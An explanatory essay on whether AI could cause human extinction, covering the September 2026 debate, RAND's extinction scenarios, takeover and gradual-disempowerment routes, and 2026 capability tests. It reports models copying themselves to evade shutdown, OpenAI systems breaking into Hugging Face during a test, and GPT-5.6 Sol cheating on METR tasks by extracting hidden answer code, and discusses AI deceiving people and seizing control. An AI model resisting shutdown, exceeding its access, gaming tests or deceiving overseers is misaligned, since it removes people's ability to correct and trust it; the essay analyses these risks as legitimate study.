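# Whether AI can pose an existential threat today, and how to reason about worst-case risks that sound ridiculous

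## The question and the public dispute of September 2026

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will kill every human or permanently take away humanity's power to shape its future. A small circle of researchers has argued about it for more than twenty years. In September 2026 the argument reached the general public and drew an objection that sounds like common sense: the AI that people know drafts emails and writes software, no such program could end humanity, and so talk of existential risk is absurd.

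The American magazine MIT Technology Review held an online event for subscribers on whether AI could really kill everyone. Readers sent in more questions than could be answered in half an hour, including one asking whether the reader was going to die. On 18 September, Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, and Grace Huckins, its AI reporter, answered as many as they could in writing.

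Huckins replied that the answer is eventually yes, and that AI might well be the cause. In *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？*, MIT Technology Review Japan's edition of the exchange, she points to AI-equipped drones that already kill people in Ukraine, and to AI-assisted attacks on hospital computers, which she expects to kill people before long. She thinks AI is unlikely to go further and kill everybody, and she is not stockpiling tinned food. But she takes the people who give the warnings seriously because, though some are eccentric, she has found them uncomfortably accurate in recent years about what AI would be able to do and how hard it would be to make it behave. That record does not show that their darker forecasts will come true.

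The other answer is a flat no. Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, a Turkish translation of the exchange, credits it to Heaven. He grants a small chance that AI will kill any particular reader, perhaps through an attack on critical infrastructure by a swarm of AI programs, but says it will not kill all of us. He sees no situation outside apocalyptic fiction in which it could, and he finds no link between the horror stories and what the technology can do or where it is heading. He allows that people who think it right to prepare for the worst, however absurd it looks, may have a point. But he worries that the fuss over doom could lead people to neglect more urgent problems with the technology that exists and the companies that make it.

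Huckins argues from a track record, which is some evidence, but forecasts that AI will soon write good software or misbehave under test can come true many times without testing the forecast of extinction. Heaven answers no but still sees reason to prepare. If present technology could not lead to extinction, there would be nothing to prepare for, so either he is less than certain of his no or it can make sense to prepare for an event one does not expect. Business Today, an Indian magazine, summarised the exchange in English and reduced his no to a statement about present-day capabilities, a much weaker claim than the one in the Turkish translation.

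### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

The magazine was responding to a dispute that had begun ten days earlier, on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He had worked there for four months, and before that at its rival OpenAI. His announcement's central claim was that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, according to Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, quotes him as adding, "Neither company is acting responsibly". The thread drew more than 110 million views on the social network X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

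Evan Hubinger backed him within minutes. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, where he leads the team that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post quoted by the columnist Tim Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*. In the same post, he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". According to Axios, Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than people, under human control. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies and governments to pace the development of the most advanced systems.

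The two posts make different claims. Coxon reported what other people believe, said that it "could" happen by the end of the decade, and gave no number. Hubinger gave his own estimate, 10% for the period to 2036. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) soon combined Hubinger's figure with Coxon's date and attributed the result to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. The earlier date makes the claim stronger. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a little over 4% by the end of 2030, and less if the danger grows as the systems improve.

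Much of the reaction concerned the motive for the warnings. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that Axios put at up to $2 trillion, and warning that its product might destroy the world could also make the product seem powerful. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likens the warnings to the plot of a science-fiction film and advises caution when an industry describes its own future. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, regards the whole story as one that the industry has imposed on everyone else. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of stressing the danger to obtain rules that would cripple smaller competitors.

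Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that warnings of this kind invite hearings, pauses and bans, which cost the companies money. That makes the marketing theory harder to believe. In the exchange that Halk TV translated, Huckins similarly argues that AI is already unpopular and that no sensible publicist would tell people it may kill them and their families. She prefers a simpler explanation, that the idea has circulated in San Francisco for years and the executives believe it. Even a proven sales motive would not settle whether the danger is real. Suspicion about the companies' evidence is somewhat justified, though, because outsiders depend heavily on the companies to learn what their unreleased systems can do.

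### The terms

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's ability to shape its own future. *Extinction* is the narrowest kind. Even a plague that killed nine in ten people would fall short of it, leaving some 800 million survivors. An existential catastrophe without extinction is harder to picture. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer, gives the example of enfeeblement, in which people hand one decision after another to machines until they can no longer direct their own future or even understand it.

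*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or switch off AI systems that act against their wishes. Software can be hard to stop because it can run in many places at once. In laboratory tests, AI models have tried to copy themselves to another server to avoid a shutdown.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. A similar problem occurs in human organisations. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, they can earn more by hanging up on customers, even though they don't hate them. Researchers' worry about AI doesn't depend on hatred either. In the best-known thought experiment, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent machine told to make paper clips turns all available matter into paper clips, including people. A much smaller case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's systems broke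 into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. The group changes quickly. In September 2026 it included OpenAI's Astra, but the model behind the first version of ChatGPT had long since dropped out. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter (a program that runs the code it receives). Unlike a chatbot that only suggests flights, an agent could compare the fares, fill in the forms and pay for the ticket. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that a growing share of programmers now supervise agents that write the code, and that those agents can set up further agents to help them.

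"Doom", the word that newspapers used most in September, has no such definition. As used in "p(doom)", the probability of doom, it covers both deliberate misuse of AI and loss of control, and outcomes of very different severity. Amodei's much-quoted 25% was for things going "really, really badly", while Hubinger's figure was for the death of all humans. Sceptics about extinction may still fear misuse. Franzen, one such sceptic, worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using it to oppress and kill others.

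### Three claims under one question

The question "Can AI kill us all?" conflates three claims: that no AI system in existence today could end humanity, that some later system might, and that preparation should start now. People who defend one of these claims often believe they have settled the others.

People disagree less about the danger of present AI than the headlines suggest. Few people are more pessimistic about AI than Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yet in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* they answer no, because they are worried about advances still to come. Showing that ChatGPT cannot exterminate anybody therefore does not refute the leading pessimists. But their answer is about a chatbot and was written for readers of a 2025 book, so it applies only loosely to the agents of autumn 2026.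 "Today's AI" also includes systems that the public has never used. Late in September, OpenAI announced that it would hold back its newest model over safety concerns, as Singal notes.

The main disagreement is about later systems. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the simplest argument that they will be different in kind. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass human beings. Pinker, a psychologist, objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that grows into omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. Alexander has the stronger argument here, because his conclusion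 does not require omniscience. But he concludes only that AI will become more intelligent than people. An argument that AI will end humanity must also show that such a system would act against people, that it would have the means, and that nobody could stop it in time.

Some of the more careful warnings include those conditions explicitly. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (the effort to prevent misalignment) and joined its board that September, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without stronger alignment than they have now. He wrote that "most people could die" if that happened. Even if some people survived, this could still be an existential catastrophe, because a permanent loss of control might end humanity's ability to shape its own future. Heaven's remark about where the technology is heading directly contradicts Christiano's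 forecast, but the weaknesses of today's chatbots do not.

Whether to prepare now is also a separate question. Suppose a river stands four metres below a town's quay in a dry August, and no rain that could fall this month would bring it to the nearest doorstep. The town engineer wants to start building a flood wall, which will take six years. A shopkeeper objects that the river cannot flood the town. He is right about this August, but the engineer may still be right about the wall, because she is thinking of what the river could do before the wall is finished.

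Let *L* be the number of years the protection takes to build, and *T* the number of years until the danger could first arrive. The town can safely wait only while *T* is greater than *L*. The shopkeeper's observation shows only that *T* is greater than zero. To win the argument, he would need to show that the river will never rise so far, that the town will have more than six years' warning, that the wall costs more than it is worth, or that no wall the town can build would hold.

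Sceptics about AI have arguments of these kinds, and they are better than the argument about today's systems. Sceptics can also attack the comparison with a flood, because a riverside town has old high-water marks and knows what a flood is, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe on this scale. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and she has written that forecasts of AI doom disagree so widely because the forecasters are clueless. If she is right, neither side knows *T*, which undercuts confidence that there is plenty of time as much as it undercuts Hubinger's 10%. Ignorance weakens the case for preparing more when it extends to which preparations would work, since a town that does not know where the water will come from may build its wall on the wrong bank. Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that they do not yet have a reliable way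 to keep a superintelligent system aligned.

How much this should worry the engineer depends on what she proposes to build. The measures before the United States Congress in September included a bill to require "kill switches" in powerful models, bills to make companies report serious safety incidents, and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. A ban would forgo any good the technology might do, so its supporters need a strong case that later systems are dangerous. Incident reports are a light burden by comparison. Heaven's complaint about neglected problems applies even to light measures, because public attention is limited too. Harford shares the complaint, and lists nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among the dangers that AI has pushed out of view. But incident reports would also help against harms that nobody disputes, such as the hacking of websites, and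 Huckins favours strong transparency rules partly for that reason. Someone who thinks AI can't cause extinction could therefore support those rules and still oppose the ban.

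## What an AI would need in order to end humanity

Most warnings that AI could cause human extinction don't explain how. Coxon admitted after his resignation that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. One of the few detailed attempts to find a method is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Michael Vermeer and his colleagues, who doubted that a method existed. Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, an American research institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy.

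In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove a hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed. They took three dangers that people often regard as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each. Only extinction counted, not the collapse of civilisation. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would ever try, so a scenario they found feasible could still be very improbable.

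### RAND's three scenarios

The team's most reassuring result concerned nuclear war. Vermeer expects that some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter (the cold that follows when smoke blocks sunlight) even if an AI launched all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries hold. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This contradicts the common belief, repeated in a CNN report carried by Scripps News, that nuclear weapons could kill off all human life.

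The RAND researchers also concluded that AI could not bring about the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because of strict safeguards in the command systems. That conclusion is less secure than the one about survivors, because a government could give AI models a part in launch decisions, and an AI might also mislead the officials who make them. Experts draw opposite lessons from Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that somebody had to carry the worm in on a USB drive, which shows how hard it is to reach a system with no internet connection. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh argues in Information Age that the worm shows such a system can be reached. Even if every safeguard failed, RAND's estimate of the survivors would still hold. Walsh thinks present stockpiles could kill perhaps half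 of humanity, mostly through famine.

The RAND team was less comfortable about engineered pathogens. It judged that deliberate design could probably produce a pathogen that kills nearly everyone it infects, and that an AI could help spread it around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves after hearing of the outbreak, because the AI would have to reach them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as saying that the researchers could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

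The remaining scenario was deliberately changing the atmosphere. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction even if an AI sped it up, Vermeer argues, because people would move, if necessary to the poles. The team called the industrial gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to run a vast manufacturing effort and hide its purpose from the rest of the world, and the report does not show that an AI could do this.

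Strictly, the hypothesis survived, since the team found no scenario in which AI was *conclusively* a threat. But that is a high bar, and AI could fall short of it without being safe. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the RAND team thought they should probably rule out extinction, which goes further than their findings on pathogens and the atmosphere. Vermeer ended his own article by saying it is "not absurd" to think AI could one day kill us all. By 2026 he was more dismissive, calling such predictions "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

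### Why extinction is harder than mass death

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 830,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, a catastrophe would have to kill all but about one person in two million.

No recorded plague has come close to ending humanity. Walsh points out that the Black Death killed more than a third of Europe's population and COVID-19 less than 1% of humanity. He adds that viruses which spread easily tend to be less deadly, because a virus that kills its victims quickly has little time to infect anyone else. RAND's team did not think this pattern among natural viruses would hold for a designed one. Its doubts about the pathogen scenario were about where survivors would be and how they would behave.

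Humanity is hard to wipe out because people live in almost every environment on Earth and respond to threats. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all those environments, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and outpace humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond. Slow methods are less likely to meet the last condition. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing an analysis in *Nature*, reports that an AI would need considerable ability to act in the physical world, and that people could detect and stop it before the damage became irreversible. This objection is strongest against the atmospheric scenario, because scientists around the world would be measuring the air as the gases built up.

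This arithmetic somewhat understates the risk because it assumes a single method of attack. The RAND report notes that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. It also warns that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Even a group large enough to rebuild the population under good conditions might therefore die out.

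### The four abilities on RAND's list

Vermeer and his colleagues found that an AI would need four things in all three scenarios. It would need extinction as its objective, because none of the scenarios could happen by accident. It would need control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to avoid discovery. And it would have to keep running without humans to maintain it. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

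To end humanity, an AI would need to be able to run without people. An AI that had killed 99% of humanity would still have 83 million people to find, many of them in hiding. By then there would be few workers left to run the power stations or repair the data centres. According to the RAND report, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that attacked people today would therefore disable itself before it had done most of the work of ending humanity.

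The same dependence gives a system with some other aim a reason to keep people alive. Bostrom's paper-clip machine, for example, would need people to keep its electricity running. But this protection lasts only as long as machines need human labour. Nate Soares, whose book with Yudkowsky predicts extinction, worries about robots that can build power plants and factories, including factories for more robots. He told CNN that people would "silently cross the point of no return" at that stage, because the machines could then stop anyone from switching them off. Soares has Elon Musk's planned robot army in mind, but CNN adds that Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for bringing his Optimus robots to market.

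Soares also disputes that extinction would have to be the objective. In his view, escaped AI systems that wanted to run more computers and did not care about people would by default reshape the world until nobody could live in it. This does not refute RAND's finding, which concerns three methods that do require intent. Soares's route does not require that intent, but the systems would need enough industry to alter the whole planet, and they would have to acquire it while people could still object.

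The goal could also come from a person. According to Gulf News, many AI researchers are less afraid of agents that suddenly decide to end humanity than of people, nations or groups that use AI to wipe out their adversaries. Even in RAND's pathogen scenario, humans oversee and carry out the attack. If a human supplies the goal, the AI doesn't need a murderous aim of its own, and the human can also supply laboratories and money. But a state that wants to destroy its enemies wants its own people to survive. If RAND is right that extinction by these methods requires someone to seek it, very few people have a suitable motive.

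### Intelligence and power

Much of the disagreement is about whether a sufficiently intelligent system could acquire whatever it lacked. Walsh sorts the popular scenarios into five kinds and ranks them from least to most probable. He ranks lowest the claim that a superintelligence would use some method we are too stupid to imagine, just as a dog cannot imagine thermonuclear war. The paper-clip machine, bioweapons and nuclear war follow. He considers the most probable of the five to be that people destroy themselves with AI's help.

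He objects that the paper-clip story "confuses intelligence with power", because intelligence alone does not remove real-world obstacles. A machine that wanted to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission. Even if it got permission, the public would protest, interest groups would go to court and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. He sees the growing resistance to data centres as a small version of this already happening.

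However, planning law mainly restrains builders who apply for permission, and the AI in the more worrying scenarios would hide what it was doing. Eric Xing's version of the objection does not depend on people openly opposing the AI. Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that making a dangerous virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, because the parts do not assemble themselves and one mistake can make the whole thing collapse. If a good design were enough, he says, drug development would be easy. He also points to chemical weapons, which remain rare although knowledge of them is not secret, and credits laws, police and controls on supplies.

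Xing's argument is close to Pinker's point about the need for experiments. A better plan may reduce the number of failed attempts, but somebody still has to make the attempts in a real building with real materials, which takes time and leaves traces.

The usual reply is that an AI does not need hands of its own because it could act through others, as generals and company directors do by giving orders and spending money. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, notes that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. He finds it easy to imagine a much more intelligent and strategic system tricking a scientist into making something lethal. Soares thinks an AI could use an automated laboratory instead. People can already buy some of the physical work. Walsh reports that Stanford researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses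 and paid a mail-order laboratory to produce them.

A hostile AI may also be able to take control of other machines. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from becoming bodies for hostile AI systems. It adds that robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if the robots' owners apply them properly. RAND has also run an exercise around an AI that controls robots, drones, and the systems behind power and water supplies. Such an exercise assumes that the AI has already taken control, so it can help officials prepare but is not evidence that a takeover would work.

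People may also give AI systems power without being tricked. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly let AI make decisions, including whom to kill in a war. He adds that they hand over more power as they automate more of the economy. Walsh is right that intelligence and power are different, but the difference protects people less if they give power to whatever seems intelligent.

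This reply only partly defeats Xing. It answers the objection that software cannot pick up a test tube, but a biologist deceived by an AI still faces the same failed experiments and supply controls as any other biologist, and each extra person who helps might become suspicious. Human involvement protects us only if the people involved understand what they are doing and can refuse. The Los Angeles Times columnist who cites Vermeer therefore overstates the human role when he argues that everything an AI does comes down to human activity, so only the humans need watching. RAND's list already includes persuading people to help.

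Soares argues more boldly that the details do not matter. He fears an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and develop its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. It would gain that ability through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Xing calls this kind of appeal "handwaving" and says that laws need a chain of physical evidence. He is right that pointing to an unnamed technology cannot show that extinction is feasible. But the vagueness also makes Soares's claim hard to refute, because the obstacles to known methods may not apply to an unknown one. They disagree largely about the burden of proof, and RAND's study cannot settle that disagreement because it examined only dangers that people already understand.

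### Losing control without dying

All the routes described so far end in human extinction. An AI would need a different set of abilities to cause an existential catastrophe without extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory disagrees with RAND on this point. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that an AI would take control first and kill afterwards, if at all. Once in control, the AI could order some people to kill the others, and past genocides show that this does not take advanced technology. It would also not need to hurry, because if people could never remove it, it would have billions of years to finish.

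If this is right, two of RAND's obstacles become much smaller. The AI would not need to run without human maintainers, since its subjects could maintain it, and it could stop hiding once nobody was able to resist. Acting slowly would not give people a chance to respond either. But the argument covers only what an AI could do once it had complete control, not how it would get that control, which is the hardest step. All the friction Walsh describes would come before the takeover, when courts, armies and engineers could still act.

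To be an existential catastrophe, a takeover would also have to be permanent. If nobody could switch off an AI for a month, that would be an emergency, possibly a terrible one, but people would then regain control. The AI would have to withstand every later attempt to correct it, including attempts by people not yet born. In one respect, this would be easier than the extinction RAND considered, because the AI could ignore a remote village that had no means of changing anything, rather than having to kill everyone there.

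### Gradual disempowerment and accumulating damage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary, step-by-step progress in AI could erode human influence over the systems society depends on, such as the economy, politics and culture. On this account, current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this without a takeover, a hostile AI or a single leap in ability.

A government that depends on income tax and army recruits has a practical reason to keep its people healthy and reasonably content. If machines gradually take over most of the work and the fighting, officials may still mean well, but they have one less reason to listen to the public. A company or country that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to rivals that don't. Each step towards handing over control can look sensible to the person who takes it. People may end up alive and even comfortable,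 as in the enfeeblement that the Wall Street Journal's explainer describes, but unable to change course.

The friction Walsh describes may fail here. His protesters and litigants can stop a factory because courts and politicians still respond to them, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will slowly stop responding. Slow change is reassuring in RAND's scenarios because it gives people time to react, but it is much less reassuring when people are losing their ability to react. This route can also end in death. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January 2026 Imagining the Digital Future Center essay by a co-author of the disempowerment work, says that extinction could come either quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually.

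The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has a related idea, but hers ends in collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones. The philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and most writers on AI have pictured a superintelligence suddenly seizing power. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms, usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy, could instead build up until they pass a critical threshold. Each harm would make society less able to absorb the next, until a shock it would once have survived brings it down.

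In the scenario Walsh considers most probable, AI destroys jobs, fills public debate with falsehoods, polarizes politics and replaces human company with imitations, until society breaks down and can no longer support human life at any scale. The AI in this scenario needs neither superhuman intelligence nor superhuman power, so the scenario doesn't assume that one brings the other. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux similarly describes a "slow-moving catastrophe" that would require no superintelligence and would continue effects already under way, such as the damage social media does to institutions.

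His colleague Jonathan Welburn also names the collapse of the whole system as his worst case, but he expects it to be temporary, with harm that could last for generations. The possibility of recovery is the best objection to the accumulative account as a story about *existential* risk. Societies have collapsed before, and people have built new ones. For the damage to count as existential, something would have to prevent recovery for good, and listing present harms does not identify what would. In gradual disempowerment, the machines could prevent recovery because they would still be running things, but a general collapse would probably disable the data centres too.

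*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. The account by Kulveit and colleagues depends on continued small advances rather than one great breakthrough. If progress stalled while machines still depended on human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The gradual routes therefore require less of any one AI system than RAND's scenarios do, but they also require years of further development and a long failure by governments and voters to correct problems they can see.

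The table below compares the requirements. All three of RAND's scenarios assume long-range planning, though it is not one of the four abilities RAND lists. A human ally could supply the planning or the goal instead of the AI.

| Requirement | Killing everyone | Taking permanent control | Gradual disempowerment or accumulating damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent or assigned goal | Extinction, or a goal whose pursuit makes the Earth uninhabitable | Any goal that people might obstruct | None; ordinary incentives are enough |
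| Long-range planning | Many steps, some of them after society has collapsed | Enough to gain control and keep it | None by the AI |
| Concealment | Until people can no longer stop the attack | Until people can no longer switch the AI off | None, but people must tolerate or overlook the trend |
| Reach into the physical world | Weapons, laboratories or factories, and then every refuge | People, money and existing machines | Whatever people hand over |
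| Survival without human maintenance | Essential | Unnecessary while people still work for the AI | Unnecessary |

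## What the AI systems of 2026 can and cannot do

The *inability argument* concludes that a system is safe because it lacks the abilities that a catastrophe would require. Applied to human extinction, it runs like this:

1. An AI could end humanity by itself only if it had a goal that led to everyone's death, could carry out a long plan, could hide the plan until it was too late to stop, could act in the physical world, and could keep running without human maintenance.
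2. No AI system in existence meets all of these requirements.
3. Therefore no AI system in existence could end humanity by itself.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a sceptic can establish the second premise by finding a single unmet requirement. The argument applies only to an AI acting by itself, because a human partner could supply what the AI lacks.

Judging whether the second premise is true depends on tests, which can mislead in both directions. An AI may pass a test that leaves out the hardest part of the real task, or fail one because a safety filter blocked its answers or the testers gave it poor tools. Outside testers also rarely see the strongest systems, which companies use internally before they release them. Test results for public models therefore show only the minimum that the best systems can do. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had unusually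 good access in autumn 2026, when four of its researchers spent 11 weeks on a study at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the models responsible were unreleased and had finished training between July and October. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

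### Planning over days and weeks

The usual measure of how big a job an AI can handle is its *time horizon*. This is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). At that time, OpenAI's o3, a leading model, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes at a 50% success rate.

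METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. Then it sets an AI agent the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. If *t* is that time and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

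*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success and *k* sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. At 80% success, its horizon was only about 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam. If 16 hours were exact, *k* would equal 1, and the model would complete a 40-hour task about 29% of the time. The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

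METR could say only "at least" because it had run short of hard tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in that round, scored 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

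The exact number also depends on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous outside analyst, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A model rated at 16 hours could therefore have a horizon anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. Tasks of either length are far beyond drafting emails but far short of a campaign lasting years.

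On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the figure to the news site The Information. Most of the times given for people to complete tasks in METR's new set are still estimates.

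### Work that no computer can mark

METR's older tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Someone planning to seize control of a country would have neither. The November tasks therefore included some that need judgement. In one, AI models designed new AI tests for METR, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The gap may be closing, since METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. With so few judgement tasks, it is hard to say how wide the gap is.

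*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes a more natural experiment. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced much the same outcome. Two case studies cannot establish a failure rate, but the agents failed at the same kind of work that caused trouble in METR's tests.

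Cheating makes the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Cheating this way fails the assigned task, but it takes some skill. The model's time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these attempts that the estimate meant little.

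OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October, on tasks from OpenAI's own researchers, the company's agents completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI staff, the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people, though one specialist credited an agent with important suggestions.

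Naam uses such data to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents can handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to the material, and Naam accepts that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap, so his criticism holds, though in a milder form than his headline suggests.

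SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, found similar limits when it gave 20 models long, realistic tasks in 11 fields, with up to eight hours for each task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores in cybersecurity and biology. The start-ups that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they have a commercial reason to write tasks that current models fail. The 12% score therefore probably understates what the agents can do, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can already run any office.

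Reliability matters more for a secret attack than for office work, where somebody can notice a bad result and start again. If a plan has twenty stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, the plan succeeds about 1% of the time. Retrying would help with only some failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An unreliable attacker is more dangerous if its failures go unnoticed, especially if hundreds of copies are working at once, so the danger depends on how closely people are watching.

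### Breaking into computers and spreading

AI agents come closest to expert human performance in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first survey to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do this. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

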